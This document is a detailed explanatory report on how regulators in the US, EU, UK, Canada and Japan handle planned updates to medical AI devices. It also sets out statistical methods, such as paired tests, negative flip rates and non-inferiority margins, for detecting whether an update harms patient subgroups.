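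When an update fails its test, patients keep the old version, which can be a poor outcome if that version is getting worse. The manufacturer can retrain the model and try again, or submit the failed update to FDA for an ordinary review. Relaxing the criterion generally requires a new submission too, because it changes the plan.

FDA calls it a "deviation" when the manufacturer does not or cannot follow the plan. Its examples include problems with data management, retraining failures and missed performance criteria. A manufacturer that shelves a failed update is doing what its plan requires, so the violation is presumably releasing the update. Deciding not to use a plan at all is not a deviation.

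A deviation generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that a company may not sell across state lines. FDA can then seize the devices or seek a court order.

When the manufacturer follows the plan, it keeps the evidence in its own quality system. If it later makes another submission for the device, FDA expects a summary of past changes but does not intend to judge again whether they were adequate. FDA may therefore never individually review an update that meets every criterion but harms some patients.

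### The ventilator example

In one of FDA's examples, a device recommends ventilator settings, such as the volume of air in each breath, and a health professional enters them. The manufacturer had too little data on patients with a certain disorder. Its plan allows it to retrain the model for these patients and make the recommended settings less variable, within a stated limit.

In the first scenario, the manufacturer collects the new data and retrains the model. The manufacturer then uses the methods and acceptance criteria in its protocol to check the model's recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events. The update passes, and the manufacturer installs it only at the hospitals where it applies, without needing a new submission.

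In the second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model for the same patients but has to depart from the protocol by using a different reference standard, which is the method for deciding what the correct answer was. FDA would require a new submission, even though the plan listed the retraining.

As with the tuberculosis tests, a new reference standard changes which answers count as correct, so passing the old criterion no longer means what it did when FDA agreed to it. This is true even though the patients and the purpose are the same in both scenarios, and even if FDA doesn't think the second update is worse.

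The example is less reassuring about everyone else on a ventilator. Suppose the hospitals in the first scenario have 1,000 ventilated patients, of whom 100 have the disorder, and the retrained model serves all of them. These hypothetical figures show how many get an acceptable recommendation:

| | Patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the disorder | 100 | 60 | 75 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 810 | 795 |
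| Total | 1,000 | 870 | 870 |

The update succeeds for the group it was meant to help, and the total does not change, but at least 15 other patients lose an acceptable recommendation. Neither a criterion for the patients with the disorder nor one for the total would detect this. A criterion for the other 900 would detect it only if the margin were smaller than their loss of 1.7 percentage points.

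FDA recommends testing whether an update preserves performance it was not meant to change. A good ventilator plan would therefore include a criterion for the remaining patients. Whether that criterion would be strict enough depends on what the manufacturer proposes and the reviewer accepts.

### How often manufacturers use plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had such a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The first of the 43 dates from the third quarter of 2023.

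Dabek and colleagues looked for four elements in each plan:

| Element | Share of plans reporting it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

Some elements may be missing only from the public description, because manufacturers can withhold trade secrets. The omission is still a problem for a hospital deciding whether to accept future updates. A plan can also report all four elements without setting a criterion for any subgroup, so the 72% figure measures completeness and is only weak evidence of how well the plans protect patients.

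Dabek and colleagues see the low uptake as a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. They found that manufacturers with different levels of experience could obtain plans, and concluded that the barriers to uptake remain unidentified. One likely barrier is that a manufacturer has to specify its next model's tests and targets before it has the data to train that model.

Another explanation is that manufacturers rarely retrain their models. Wu and colleagues studied 416 AI devices using FDA documents up to July 2023, and found that manufacturers had reported retraining only six on new data and disclosed the amount of added data for three of those. Wu and colleagues suspect that manufacturers can make more money by marketing new features than by improving an existing model.

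Six is probably an undercount. The documents for another 22 devices mention a change to the model without explaining it, and they would omit changes that the manufacturer considered minor. The study also ended just as the first plans were appearing. But later evidence suggests that model changes are still uncommon. *AEGIS*, a paper on the oversight of adaptive medical AI, counts more than 1,500 authorized devices by June 2026 and describes marketed models as generally locked after authorization.

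### Fibresolve, an update under a real plan

Fibresolve, made by the California company IMVARIA, analyzes CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a progressive scarring of the lungs. FDA authorized the first version together with a plan for updating it, and IMVARIA developed the second version under that plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), which IMVARIA staff co-wrote, describes the second version.

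The first version uses only the scan. The second adds a new type of neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these is unavailable, the software uses the first version.

The plan required the update to meet three kinds of criteria:

- Overall performance had to meet the original device's targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%.
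- Neither measure could be worse than the first version's by more than a margin of 10 percentage points.
- The company had to compare subgroups with the first version and confirm non-inferiority before release.

To its credit, this plan addresses subgroups. The published results are less clear about what standard a subgroup had to meet. They include analyses by age, sex, lung function and scanner type, among others, but Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and warn against drawing conclusions about any single group.

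The overall margin is also generous. The first version's sensitivity was 41%, so a true loss of 10 points would mean missing about a quarter of the IPF patients it used to detect.

The actual update did much better than that. Both versions analyzed the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had IPF. The second version flagged 37 of those 83, compared with 34 for the first, and cleared 191 of the 217 patients without IPF, compared with 188. The versions agreed on 290 patients. These figures imply that eight patients gained a correct answer and two lost one. The first version was right about 222 patients, so the negative flip rate was 2 in 222, or about 0.9%.

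Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues do not report those flips directly. Their paired test gave a p-value of 1.00, meaning no sign of a difference, but that value fits a comparison of how many patients each version flagged, which was 63 for both. A test of how often each version was right, with eight gains and two losses, would give a p-value of about 0.11. That is some sign of an improvement, but too weak to establish one.

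The gains were also uneven. Among 54 patients whose lung disease doctors could not classify, the updated software correctly ruled out IPF in 44, up from 41. Among the other 163 patients without IPF, the number stayed at 147. All of the net gain in specificity therefore came from the patients whose true diagnosis was least certain. For IPF patients with well-preserved lung function, sensitivity was 11.8% with both versions, so the update brought no net benefit to a group whose disease the software already usually missed.

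The test could reveal even less about racial minorities. About 86% of the patients were White, so roughly 43 were not. At the study's average rate, about 12 of those 43 would have IPF. If an update turned a correct answer into a wrong one for 10% of such patients, a test on 12 of them would miss the problem entirely about 28% of the time.

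## How other countries handle planned changes to medical software

The FDA's authorization of a change plan does not apply outside the United States. A manufacturer that sells the same software in Europe or Japan has to satisfy a different reviewer, and may have to wait for permission to release an update that its American customers already have. So far, regulators agree more on what a plan should contain than on whether to accept one.

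### The international document on change plans

Regulators elsewhere took an interest in change plans after Congress authorized them in 2022, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. On August 6, 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group that includes the US, EU, UK, Canadian, Japanese, Chinese and South Korean regulators, published a joint document on the subject. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), known as N90, has five principles:

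- Focused and bounded: the plan describes specific changes, all within the original intended use.
- Risk-based: the manufacturer designs and carries out the plan as part of its ordinary risk management.
- Evidence-based: evidence from the whole life of the product shows that its benefits outweigh its risks.
- Transparent: users know how the software performs before and after a change.
- Total product lifecycle: the manufacturer keeps taking in new data and users' comments.

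N90's three elements are the three parts of an FDA plan under slightly different names: a description of changes, a change plan and an impact assessment. As in the United States, the manufacturer must have a way to prevent the release of any change that fails its acceptance criteria. A plan is optional, and IMDRF suggests that a manufacturer worried about delaying its launch could submit one with its first change rather than with the original application.

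The draft covers all medical device software, whether or not it uses AI. McCarty (2025), in *FDA, IMDRF at loggerheads over scope of PCCP guidances*, pointed out that it overlapped awkwardly with FDA's separate policies for AI software and for all other devices.

The most useful passage for patients describes acceptance criteria that are "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful". A promise that accuracy "will improve" is not quantitative. A rise from 85.0% to 85.1% could be statistically sound in a large enough test but would hardly be clinically meaningful. A criterion for accuracy alone could also fail this standard, because it doesn't distinguish missed illnesses from false alarms.

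However, this wording comes from a list of details that a change plan "may provide, as applicable". N90 also states that it does not set regulatory requirements, define which changes are acceptable or replace any country's law. Each regulator decides whether to put it into practice. IMDRF's report on the use of its documents (IMDRF, 2026) notes that implementation may take at least a year. That report, dated September 1, 2026, does not yet list N90. A regulator can also adopt a document "partly" by leaving out some of its principles or applying it to fewer products.

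### What N90 asks about groups and earlier correct answers

N90 has no acceptance criterion for subgroups and does not discuss groups that an update makes worse off. It does mention groups of patients that an update might benefit. For example, a manufacturer might use newer data to extend a model to more of its existing patient population, or adapt the software at one hospital to serve underserved patients better.

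It also does not recommend that manufacturers count negative flips, though two of its recommendations come close. Testing should generally show that the software still meets requirements that the change could unintentionally affect. The impact assessment may also compare the software with each change against the software without any changes.

If the manufacturer ran both versions on the same patients, it could count the flips at almost no extra cost. But N90 does not require the manufacturer to use the same patients for both versions or to report results by group. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a manufacturer could report the overall gain and leave out the small group's loss.

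An international document can reasonably not set a maximum loss, since the right limit for a skin lesion app would be wrong for a sepsis alarm. But that does not justify leaving out the comparison, because IMDRF could have asked for flips and subgroup results without deciding how many losses are too many.

### Changes under the EU's device rules

In the EU, most devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organization that national authorities designate to assess devices. The European Commission describes most of these bodies as private and for-profit, though they work in the public interest. So the reviewer is usually a company that charges the manufacturer a fee rather than a government agency like the FDA.

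Under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the main EU law on devices, the rules for changes depend on the type of certificate a device has. The riskiest devices have a certificate for their own technical documentation, and the notified body must approve any change that could affect the device's safety, its performance or the conditions for using it. This threshold is close to FDA's for devices with premarket approval.

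Most diagnostic software is in a lower risk class. Its certificate covers the manufacturer's quality management system, and the notified body examines the technical documentation of only a sample of devices. The manufacturer must tell the notified body about substantial changes to the quality system or the range of devices. The requirements for changing one device's design depend largely on the notified body's procedures and its contract with the manufacturer, so two manufacturers that retrain similar models could face different requirements.

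The phrase "significant change" also has a special meaning for older products. During a transition period, a manufacturer can keep selling a device with a certificate from before the MDR only if it makes no significant change to the design or intended purpose. This gives manufacturers an incentive to leave an old model unchanged, even if its performance is declining.

If the notified body does have to assess a change, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) sets maximum times:

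| Stage | Maximum time |
|---|---|
| Review the proposed change and decide whether it needs further assessment | 30 days |
| Carry out the further assessment | 90 days |
| Issue a supplement to the certificate | 20 days |

These add up to 140 days, but the notified body can stop the clock up to five times during the first two stages while it waits for the manufacturer to answer questions. Five pauses of 30 days each would bring the total to 290 days. The clock also stops if the notified body needs an opinion from an expert panel or a regulator. The notified body can't use a missed deadline as a reason to refuse the change.

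### The second test under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

In June 2025, the European Commission announced guidance on how this fits with the MDR (*MDCG 2025-6*, 2025). According to OpenRegulatory's summary of the guidance, *MDCG 2025-6*, a substantial modification is separate from a significant change under the device rules, so a manufacturer has to apply both tests. Changes to a learning system are not substantial if the technical documentation clearly specified them from the start and the original assessment covered them.

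The AI Act already has something like a change plan, but a manufacturer that describes a retraining in advance and satisfies the Act could still have to wait for the notified body to approve it under the MDR. The notified body assesses compliance with both laws in one procedure, which limits the duplication.

The AI Act requires the technical documentation to state the system's accuracy overall and for specific groups of people on whom the manufacturer intends it to be used. For the hypothetical update, a reviewer could then see the small group's 70%. But the act sets no minimum for a group, and the requirement helps only if the manufacturer treats the affected patients as a group. The documentation might not mention patients who share an old scanner, for example.

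These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for "stand-alone" high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists medical devices among the products with the 2028 date. "Stand-alone" refers to uses such as recruitment and education, so a chest X-ray program that needs a notified body falls under the 2028 date even if the manufacturer sells it without hardware.

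AI systems already on the market by the deadline must meet the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. As with the older device certificates, a manufacturer can avoid the new obligations by not updating its product.

### A pending revision that would add change plans

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules. The proposal's annex would make notified bodies distinguish between changes that a manufacturer need not report, changes that it must report but can make without approval, and changes that need approval first. "Where appropriate", the notified body and the manufacturer would also agree on a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer could then make the changes in the plan without informing the notified body beforehand.

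That clause is a single sentence that does not list the parts of a plan, require acceptance criteria or mention subgroups. The notified body would presumably look to N90 for the details, but N90 omits the same things. The notified body, a private company, could therefore agree a plan with its own customer, the manufacturer, under terms that patients and hospitals can't see.

Under the proposal, the notified body would learn about the updates later, from a summary of changes that manufacturers must submit at set intervals along with data on how the device has performed in use. Notified bodies would audit manufacturers every 12 months, or every 24 if earlier audits and safety data raised no concerns. A harmful update could be in use for much of that time before anyone outside the company examined it.

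The Commission's proposal would also move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, so that the high-risk duties no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could write similar requirements into the device rules, "taking into account" those of the AI Act, but it would not have to. If the proposal becomes law before August 2028, the duty to document accuracy by group might never take effect for medical software. This duty is worth keeping because the proposed clause on change plans contains nothing to replace it, though there is a fair case for removing rules that overlap.

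Even if the revision passes, manufacturers may not benefit immediately. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) points out that notified bodies would have to rewrite their procedures, and perhaps their contracts, before changes became easier to handle.

The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* reported on November 25, 2026, that the full Parliament would vote in December. The member states' governments also have to agree to the final text, so the clause on change plans could still change.

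### The United Kingdom, Canada and Asia

Within the UK, Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules, while Great Britain has its own, based on regulations from 2002. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum* on the Commission's proposal describes how each proposed change would widen or narrow the difference. If the EU adopts change plans and Great Britain does not, a hospital in Belfast could receive an update under a plan while a hospital in Liverpool waits for a separate decision.

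In 2023 the UK regulator, the MHRA, joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing guiding principles on change plans for machine learning devices. N90 cites these principles and uses the same five headings. Like N90, the principles are not binding, and they do not by themselves give a manufacturer a legal route to update a device.

In February 2025 Health Canada issued guidance that lets a manufacturer include a change plan, which the agency reviews, in its application for a device license. Health Canada also asks manufacturers to consider differences between patients, including sex and gender, which gives a reviewer grounds to ask about an affected group. The guidance does not limit how much worse a group's results may get.

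Japan has had a comparable scheme since 2020. A manufacturer can ask the regulator to confirm a plan for future changes. It must then notify the regulator before making each change, but does not need a new approval. Unlike the American regulator, Japan's learns about every planned update before patients are exposed to it, though a notice involves much less scrutiny than a review.

The best sign of where China and South Korea are heading is how they use IMDRF's related documents. Both have fully implemented its 2025 principles on good machine learning practice, as have the UK, Canada and Japan. Canada, Japan and South Korea have also fully implemented a 2025 document on describing medical software and its risks, which China and the UK have implemented only in part. These are the regulators' own assessments, and implementing either document does not commit a country to accepting change plans.

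### One retrained chest X-ray model in three jurisdictions

Suppose the update in the 1,000-patient example is a new version of a model that detects pneumothorax on chest X-rays. The manufacturer has retrained the model on more images of the same kind and has not changed its intended use. Overall accuracy rises from 85% to 88%, but accuracy in the small group falls from 80% to 70%. The manufacturer's change plan covers this retraining, and its only acceptance criterion is that overall accuracy must not fall.

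| | Who accepts the plan | What happens before release |
|---|---|---|
| United States | FDA | Nothing further, if the update passes |
| EU, current rules | The MDR has no provision for a plan | The notified body assesses the change if it counts as significant |
| EU, proposed revision | Notified body | Nothing further, if the update passes |
| Japan | Government regulator | The manufacturer notifies the regulator |

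In the United States, the manufacturer can release the update as soon as it meets its criterion. The small group's only protection is the chance that an FDA reviewer noticed, when the manufacturer submitted the plan, that it had no criterion for that group. Japan's regulator has the same chance to notice the omission and also receives a notice, but the notice won't reveal the problem if the manufacturer reports only that the update met its criterion.

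Of the four routes, only the current EU rules create a possibility that someone outside the company might examine the actual results before release. This review would delay the update's benefits. If the hospitals using the software X-ray 1,000 patients a month, the update produces a net gain of 30 correct answers a month, so a 140-day review would mean about 138 fewer correct answers.

If the reviewer noticed the small group's losses and the manufacturer kept the old version for those patients, 890 patients in 1,000 would get a correct answer instead of 880. At 10 extra correct answers a month, making up for the delay would take about 14 months. A manufacturer that retrains every year would have replaced the model by then. On total accuracy alone, the slow review is therefore hard to justify, and a plan with a criterion for the small group would do better than a slow review or the plan in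 this example.

The total doesn't show that the delay would harm the large group and help the small one. During those 140 days, American hospitals would use the new version and European hospitals the old one. Patients in the large group would get a correct answer 90% of the time in the United States and about 86% in Europe. For patients in the small group, the rates would be 70% in the United States and 80% in Europe.

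## Testing an update patient by patient and group by group

A criterion meant to protect a small group is useful only if the test used to apply it can detect harm to that group. Many tests can't, because they run the old and new versions on different patients, report only combined results for all patients, or include too few of the patients at risk.

### Running both versions on the same patients

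Suppose a manufacturer tests the old version on 1,000 patients and the new version on another 1,000, then compares the two accuracies. No patient gets a result from both versions, so the test can't show whether the update changed any patient's result. And if the second 1,000 patients are easier to diagnose, the new version will look better than it is.

A paired test, which runs both versions on the same patients, solves both problems and is also more precise. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the change in accuracy in the earlier 1,000-patient example. Each interval is a range of plausible values for the true change, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true change in 95% of tests.

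| | Measured change | Interval, same patients | Interval, different patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +3 points | +1.1 to +4.9 | 0.0 to +6.0 |
| Small group | −10 points | −18.5 to −1.5 | −21.9 to +1.9 |

Testing the old and new versions on the same patients shows that the small group lost accuracy. If the manufacturer tested each version on different patients, it would need twice as many people and still couldn't rule out a small gain in that group.

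The test patients must be new to both versions, because a model usually does better on cases it trained on. The test exaggerates the update's losses if the old version trained on some of these patients, and hides losses if the new version did. FDA therefore wants manufacturers to explain how the training and test data for each version are related, according to its December 2024 guidance on change plans.

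Stored records are the cheapest source of patients for a paired test, but they can favor one version. If a hospital gave a follow-up test only to patients whom the old version flagged, an ill patient whom only the new version flags may appear healthy in the records, so the new version's correct alert counts as a false alarm. Treatment can bias the records against the old version. If doctors act on its correct alert and prevent the illness, that alert looks like a false alarm. Feng and colleagues list this effect of treatment among the difficulties of monitoring clinical AI.

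### Counting flips

A paired test sorts patients into four categories:

| | Right answer kept | Right answer lost | Right answer gained | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 755 | 15 | 55 | 75 |
| Small group | 65 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Everyone | 820 | 30 | 60 | 90 |

If *K* patients keep a right answer and *L* patients lose one, then

negative flip rate = *L* / (*K* + *L*).

The rate is 3.5% overall (30 of 850), 1.9% for the large group and 18.8% for the small group. Some machine learning papers divide by all patients instead, which would give 3% overall and 15% for the small group, so readers have to check which definition a manufacturer used.

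Researchers also use the mirror image of this rate, called backward trust compatibility:

backward trust compatibility = *K* / (*K* + *L*) = 1 − negative flip rate.

*Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) illustrates this with 11 patients. The old version is right about 9 of them. The new version is right about 10, including 8 of those 9. Accuracy improves, but backward trust compatibility is 8/9, or 89%, and the negative flip rate is 1/9, or 11%.

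The word "trust" refers to the people who use the model. Doctors learn from experience when they can rely on it. Ötles and colleagues point out that doctor and model may do worse together if an update makes errors in cases the old version got right. A new error may therefore be more dangerous than an old one, because doctors may already know to watch for the old one.

Neither measure counts positive flips. An update that changes nothing scores 100% on compatibility, so a manufacturer has to report accuracy as well.

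### Comparing how two versions rank patients

Counting flips requires a cutoff, and some hospitals don't use a fixed one. An emergency department may rank its patients by risk and admit fewer of them when it is crowded, and two surgeons may operate at different levels of risk.

The choice of cutoff can also make a good update look bad. In another example from Ötles and colleagues, both versions give every ill patient a higher score than every healthy one. Backward trust compatibility is 50%, 75% or 100%, depending on where the hospital sets the new version's cutoff.

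Their alternative considers pairs of patients, one ill and one healthy. A version ranks a pair correctly if it gives the ill patient the higher score, and AUROC is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. The new measure is

rank-based compatibility = pairs both versions rank correctly / pairs the old version ranks correctly.

The 11 patients in the first example form 30 such pairs. The old version ranks 26 correctly and the new version 28, so AUROC rises from about 0.87 to 0.93. The new version corrects three pairs and reverses one that used to be right. It still ranks 25 of the original 26 correctly, so rank-based compatibility is 25/26, or about 96%.

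Ötles and colleagues suggest using backward trust compatibility for alerts that depend on a fixed cutoff, such as sepsis warnings, and the rank-based measure for tools that help doctors prioritize patients. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows what counts as a good score on the rank-based measure, and they did not study how doctors respond to changed rankings.

The rank-based measure would miss one of the most common problems with updates. If a new version raises everyone's score but keeps patients in the same order, rank-based compatibility is 100%, but a hospital that kept its old cutoff would get many more false alarms, as in the tuberculosis comparison from Ho Chi Minh City. A manufacturer whose customers use cutoffs should therefore also count flips at those cutoffs.

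The measure can also hide errors within a small group. If a tenth of the ill patients and a tenth of the healthy ones belong to the group, only 1% of all pairs contain two of its members. Errors in ranking those patients against each other would barely affect the overall figure, so the manufacturer needs to calculate the measure separately for each group.

### What AUROC alone leaves open

The AUROCs of the old and new versions set only a loose upper limit on how many correct rankings an update reversed. Suppose AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.82. The old version ranked 80% of pairs correctly, and the new version ranks 18% wrongly. In the worst case, the old version ranked all of that 18% correctly, so the update reversed 18/80, or 22.5%, of the correct rankings.

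Ötles and colleagues state this as a lower bound, which applies when the old version is better than chance and the new version is at least as good:

rank-based compatibility ≥ (old AUROC + new AUROC − 1) / old AUROC.

Here the lowest possible value is 0.62/0.80, or 77.5%, and the highest is 100%. If a manufacturer reports only the two AUROCs, its update could therefore have reversed anywhere from none to 22.5% of the correct rankings.

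Typical updates are probably far from the worst case. Ötles and colleagues trained models to predict which intensive care patients would die in the hospital, using records from 8,577 patients. They trained each original model on 1,000 patients and 150 candidate updates on another 5,000, and repeated this 40 times. When they chose among the standard updates by weighting AUROC and compatibility equally, the chosen update had an average compatibility of 0.947, meaning it reversed about 5% of the original model's correct rankings. A different training method can reduce that share.

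Totals for accuracy or sensitivity leave a similar gap, as in the comparison of Epic's two sepsis models. If a manufacturer reports only that the small group's accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, the group's negative flip rate could be anywhere from 12.5% to 37.5%.

### McNemar's test

Chance is an unlikely explanation for why 15 patients in the small group lost a correct answer and only 5 gained one. The standard way to check is McNemar's test, which considers only the patients whose result changed. If the two versions were equally accurate in this group, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and 20 changes would split 15 to 5 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 4% of the time.

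With *L* losses and *G* gains, a quicker version of the test calculates

(*G* − *L*)² / (*L* + *G*).

If the versions are equally accurate, the result exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The result is 5 for the small group and 10 for all patients.

The confidence interval comes from the same counts. Among *n* patients, the change in accuracy is (*G* − *L*)/*n*, and its standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary from one test to another, is

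√(*L* + *G* − (*G* − *L*)²/*n*) / *n*.

For the small group, the standard error is √19/100, or about 4.4 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of −10, from −18.5 to −1.5. These formulas are approximations that become unreliable when only a few results change.

McNemar's test shows whether an update's gains and losses balance, but not how many there are. The test statistic is zero both for an update with 30 losses and 30 gains and for one with 300 of each, although the second takes a correct answer from ten times as many patients. The p-value therefore can't replace the negative flip rate.

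### Superiority and non-inferiority

A finding of "no statistically significant difference" does not prove that an update did no harm, though many people read it that way. Suppose the small group had only 20 patients, of whom three lost a correct answer and one gained one. Accuracy would again fall by 10 points, but four tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly more than 60% of the time. A manufacturer that had to show only that no group got significantly worse could pass by testing very few patients.

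A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. The update passes only if the whole confidence interval lies above the largest allowed loss. With a margin of 5 points, the interval must lie above −5. The group of 20 fails because its interval runs from about −29 to +9. A superiority test is stricter because the whole interval must lie above zero.

The 1,000-patient update passes a superiority test for everyone. The small group fails a non-inferiority test with any margin up to 18 points.

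Regulators can reasonably require superiority for whatever the update is supposed to improve and non-inferiority for everything else. Requiring superiority in every group would block an update that helped one group and left the others unchanged.

### The patient monitor

FDA uses both standards in its patient monitor example, testing false alarms for superiority and sensitivity for non-inferiority. Brown and Szewczyk report that the August 2025 version of the guidance includes example scenarios in its appendices, so this example probably remains.

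In its example, FDA gives the baseline sensitivity as "y%" and the margin as "z%". It explains in a footnote that a completed plan should have specific criteria whenever possible. The example therefore shows what form a criterion should take, but not how much loss FDA would accept.

Suppose the retrained monitor produces the results in the earlier example, with 200 ill and 800 healthy patients. Among the healthy patients, 50 false alarms disappear and 10 new ones appear, so the monitor easily meets the first criterion. Among the ill patients, it catches 10 whom the old version missed and misses 20 whom the old version caught. Sensitivity falls by 5 points, with an interval from −10.3 to +0.3. With a margin of 10 points, the update narrowly fails because the interval extends below −10.

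If the manufacturer tested 300 ill patients and got the same proportions, the interval would be −9.3 to −0.7. The update would now pass because the test shows that the loss is smaller than the margin, even though it also shows that sensitivity has fallen. Testing more patients would not make the monitor any safer, and a generous margin can allow a loss that the test has clearly established.

FDA's wording also allows a weaker comparison. In its scenario, the update passes because its sensitivity is statistically within the margin of "the baseline sensitivity y%". A manufacturer might take this to mean the sensitivity measured in the original study. Suppose that was 85%, but the new test has easier cases and the original device would have caught 92% of them. An update that catches 86% would look 1 point better than the original when it is 6 points worse. Running the original device on the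 new patients would reveal this.

### How many patients each group needs

Power is the probability that an update passes if it really is harmless. For a non-inferiority test on paired results, the number of patients needed for 80% power is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × *D* / *M*²,

where *D* is the share of patients whose result changes in either direction and *M* is the margin. The 7.85 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of passing an update whose true loss equals the margin to 2.5%, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The formula assumes that the update makes no true difference to accuracy, so gains and losses balance.

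| Margin | 5% of results change | 10% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 157 | 314 | 628 |
| 2 points | 981 | 1,962 | 3,924 |
| 1 point | 3,924 | 7,849 | 15,698 |

If an update changes 10% of results, a group needs about 314 patients for a 5-point margin and about 1,960 for a 2-point margin. Halving the margin quadruples the number of patients. Testing the two versions on separate patients would take about 800 patients per version for a 5-point margin, if both were 85% accurate.

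Even 314 patients are enough only if the update leaves the group's accuracy unchanged. If it lowers accuracy by 1 point, which is well within the margin, the chance of passing drops from 80% to about 61%.

Only patients who have the disease count towards sensitivity. In the Norwegian mammography study, about one examination in 126 involved a cancer. At that rate, a test that needs 314 cancers in a single age group would require about 39,000 examinations from that group. A 2-point margin would require almost 250,000, more than twice the size of the whole study. Feng and colleagues note that health care generally has less and noisier data than internet companies do, though errors matter more in health care.

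Small margins for sensitivity are therefore often impractical in small groups. A manufacturer might have to accept a margin of 5 percentage points, which allows one extra missed illness for every 20 ill patients in the group. It should state the margin as extra missed illnesses, because doctors can judge whether that is acceptable more easily than they can judge "5% non-inferiority".

### When every group has to pass

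Suppose a plan tests an update in ten separate groups, each with enough patients for 80% power, and the update must pass in all ten. A harmless update would do so with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The manufacturer would have to withhold almost nine out of ten harmless updates, and patients would lose the benefits of those that improved the average.

For a harmless update to have an 80% chance of passing all ten tests, each test needs about 98% power. With a 5-point margin and 10% of results changing, that takes about 630 patients per group, or 6,300 in total. This is twice as many as before, but may be feasible for a common condition. Real groups overlap because the same patient can count toward an age band, a sex and a hospital. Overlapping groups tend to pass or fail together, so the 11% figure is too low for them.

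A more lenient rule would block an update only if a group got significantly worse. With ten separate groups and a one-sided 2.5% test in each, this rule would block a harmless update about 22% of the time. But if one group had 100 patients and truly lost 5 points, the test would detect the loss only about 36% of the time.

Because the lenient rule mostly favors approving the update and the strict rule mostly protects patients, a sensible compromise is to require non-inferiority for the few groups in which a loss is most likely or most dangerous, and to check the rest for significant losses. The manufacturer has to choose those groups before it sees the results, or it could leave out any group that failed.

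### Pooling and enriched sampling

A manufacturer with too few patients in a group can combine data from several hospitals or years. This is the best way to pool data if the patients and equipment are similar. Merging different groups is riskier. If one group of 100 patients gains 10 points and another group of 100 loses 10, the merged group shows no change.

Statisticians often use a compromise called partial pooling, which moves each group's result toward the average. The smaller the group, the further its result moves. This reduces false alarms from chance, but the estimates depend on how much the analyst expects groups to differ. In the 1,000-patient example, the average change is +3 points and the small group's is −10. Partial pooling shrinks the small group's estimated loss to about 1 point if the true changes in different groups typically vary by about 3 points around the average,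 but only to about 8 points if they vary by about 10.

Two groups are too few to show which assumption is right, so partial pooling is better suited to a test with dozens of hospitals than to deciding whether one unusual group is safe. A manufacturer that uses partial pooling should also publish the unadjusted result.

Enriched sampling means including more patients from a small group than a random sample would. If the group makes up a tenth of the population, a random sample needs about 3,140 patients to include 314 from the group. An enriched sample could have 314 from the group and 314 from everyone else. FDA asks manufacturers whether they plan to use enriched sampling for particular patient groups, disease types or care settings.

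The manufacturer then has to weight each group by its real share of the population. If the changes in the enriched test were the same as in the example, a simple average would show a loss of 2.8 points. The correctly weighted result is a gain of 3 points, because nine-tenths of actual patients belong to the large group.

If most of the extra patients come from one specialist hospital, they may be sicker than the rest of the group, and the test may measure the effect of that hospital's scanners or record-keeping.

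### Choosing the groups

In January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, FDA recommends that a device's labeling describe its performance by patient characteristics such as sex, age, race, ethnicity and disease severity, and by site and equipment. All performance estimates should have confidence intervals. If the device has more than one cutoff, the manufacturer should give subgroup results for each where applicable. FDA still planned to finalize this draft in April 2026, according to MedTech Dive.

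Testing every combination of groups is rarely possible. Two sexes, four age bands, five hospitals and three scanners make 120 combinations. Testing 314 patients in each would require almost 38,000 patients, and many combinations would include hardly any ill patients.

The reason for an update can help narrow the list of groups to test. If the new training data come mostly from one hospital, patients at other hospitals are at risk. If the update adds an input, such as a lab result, patients who often lack that result are at risk. If the update removes data, it is likely to harm patients who resemble the people in those data.

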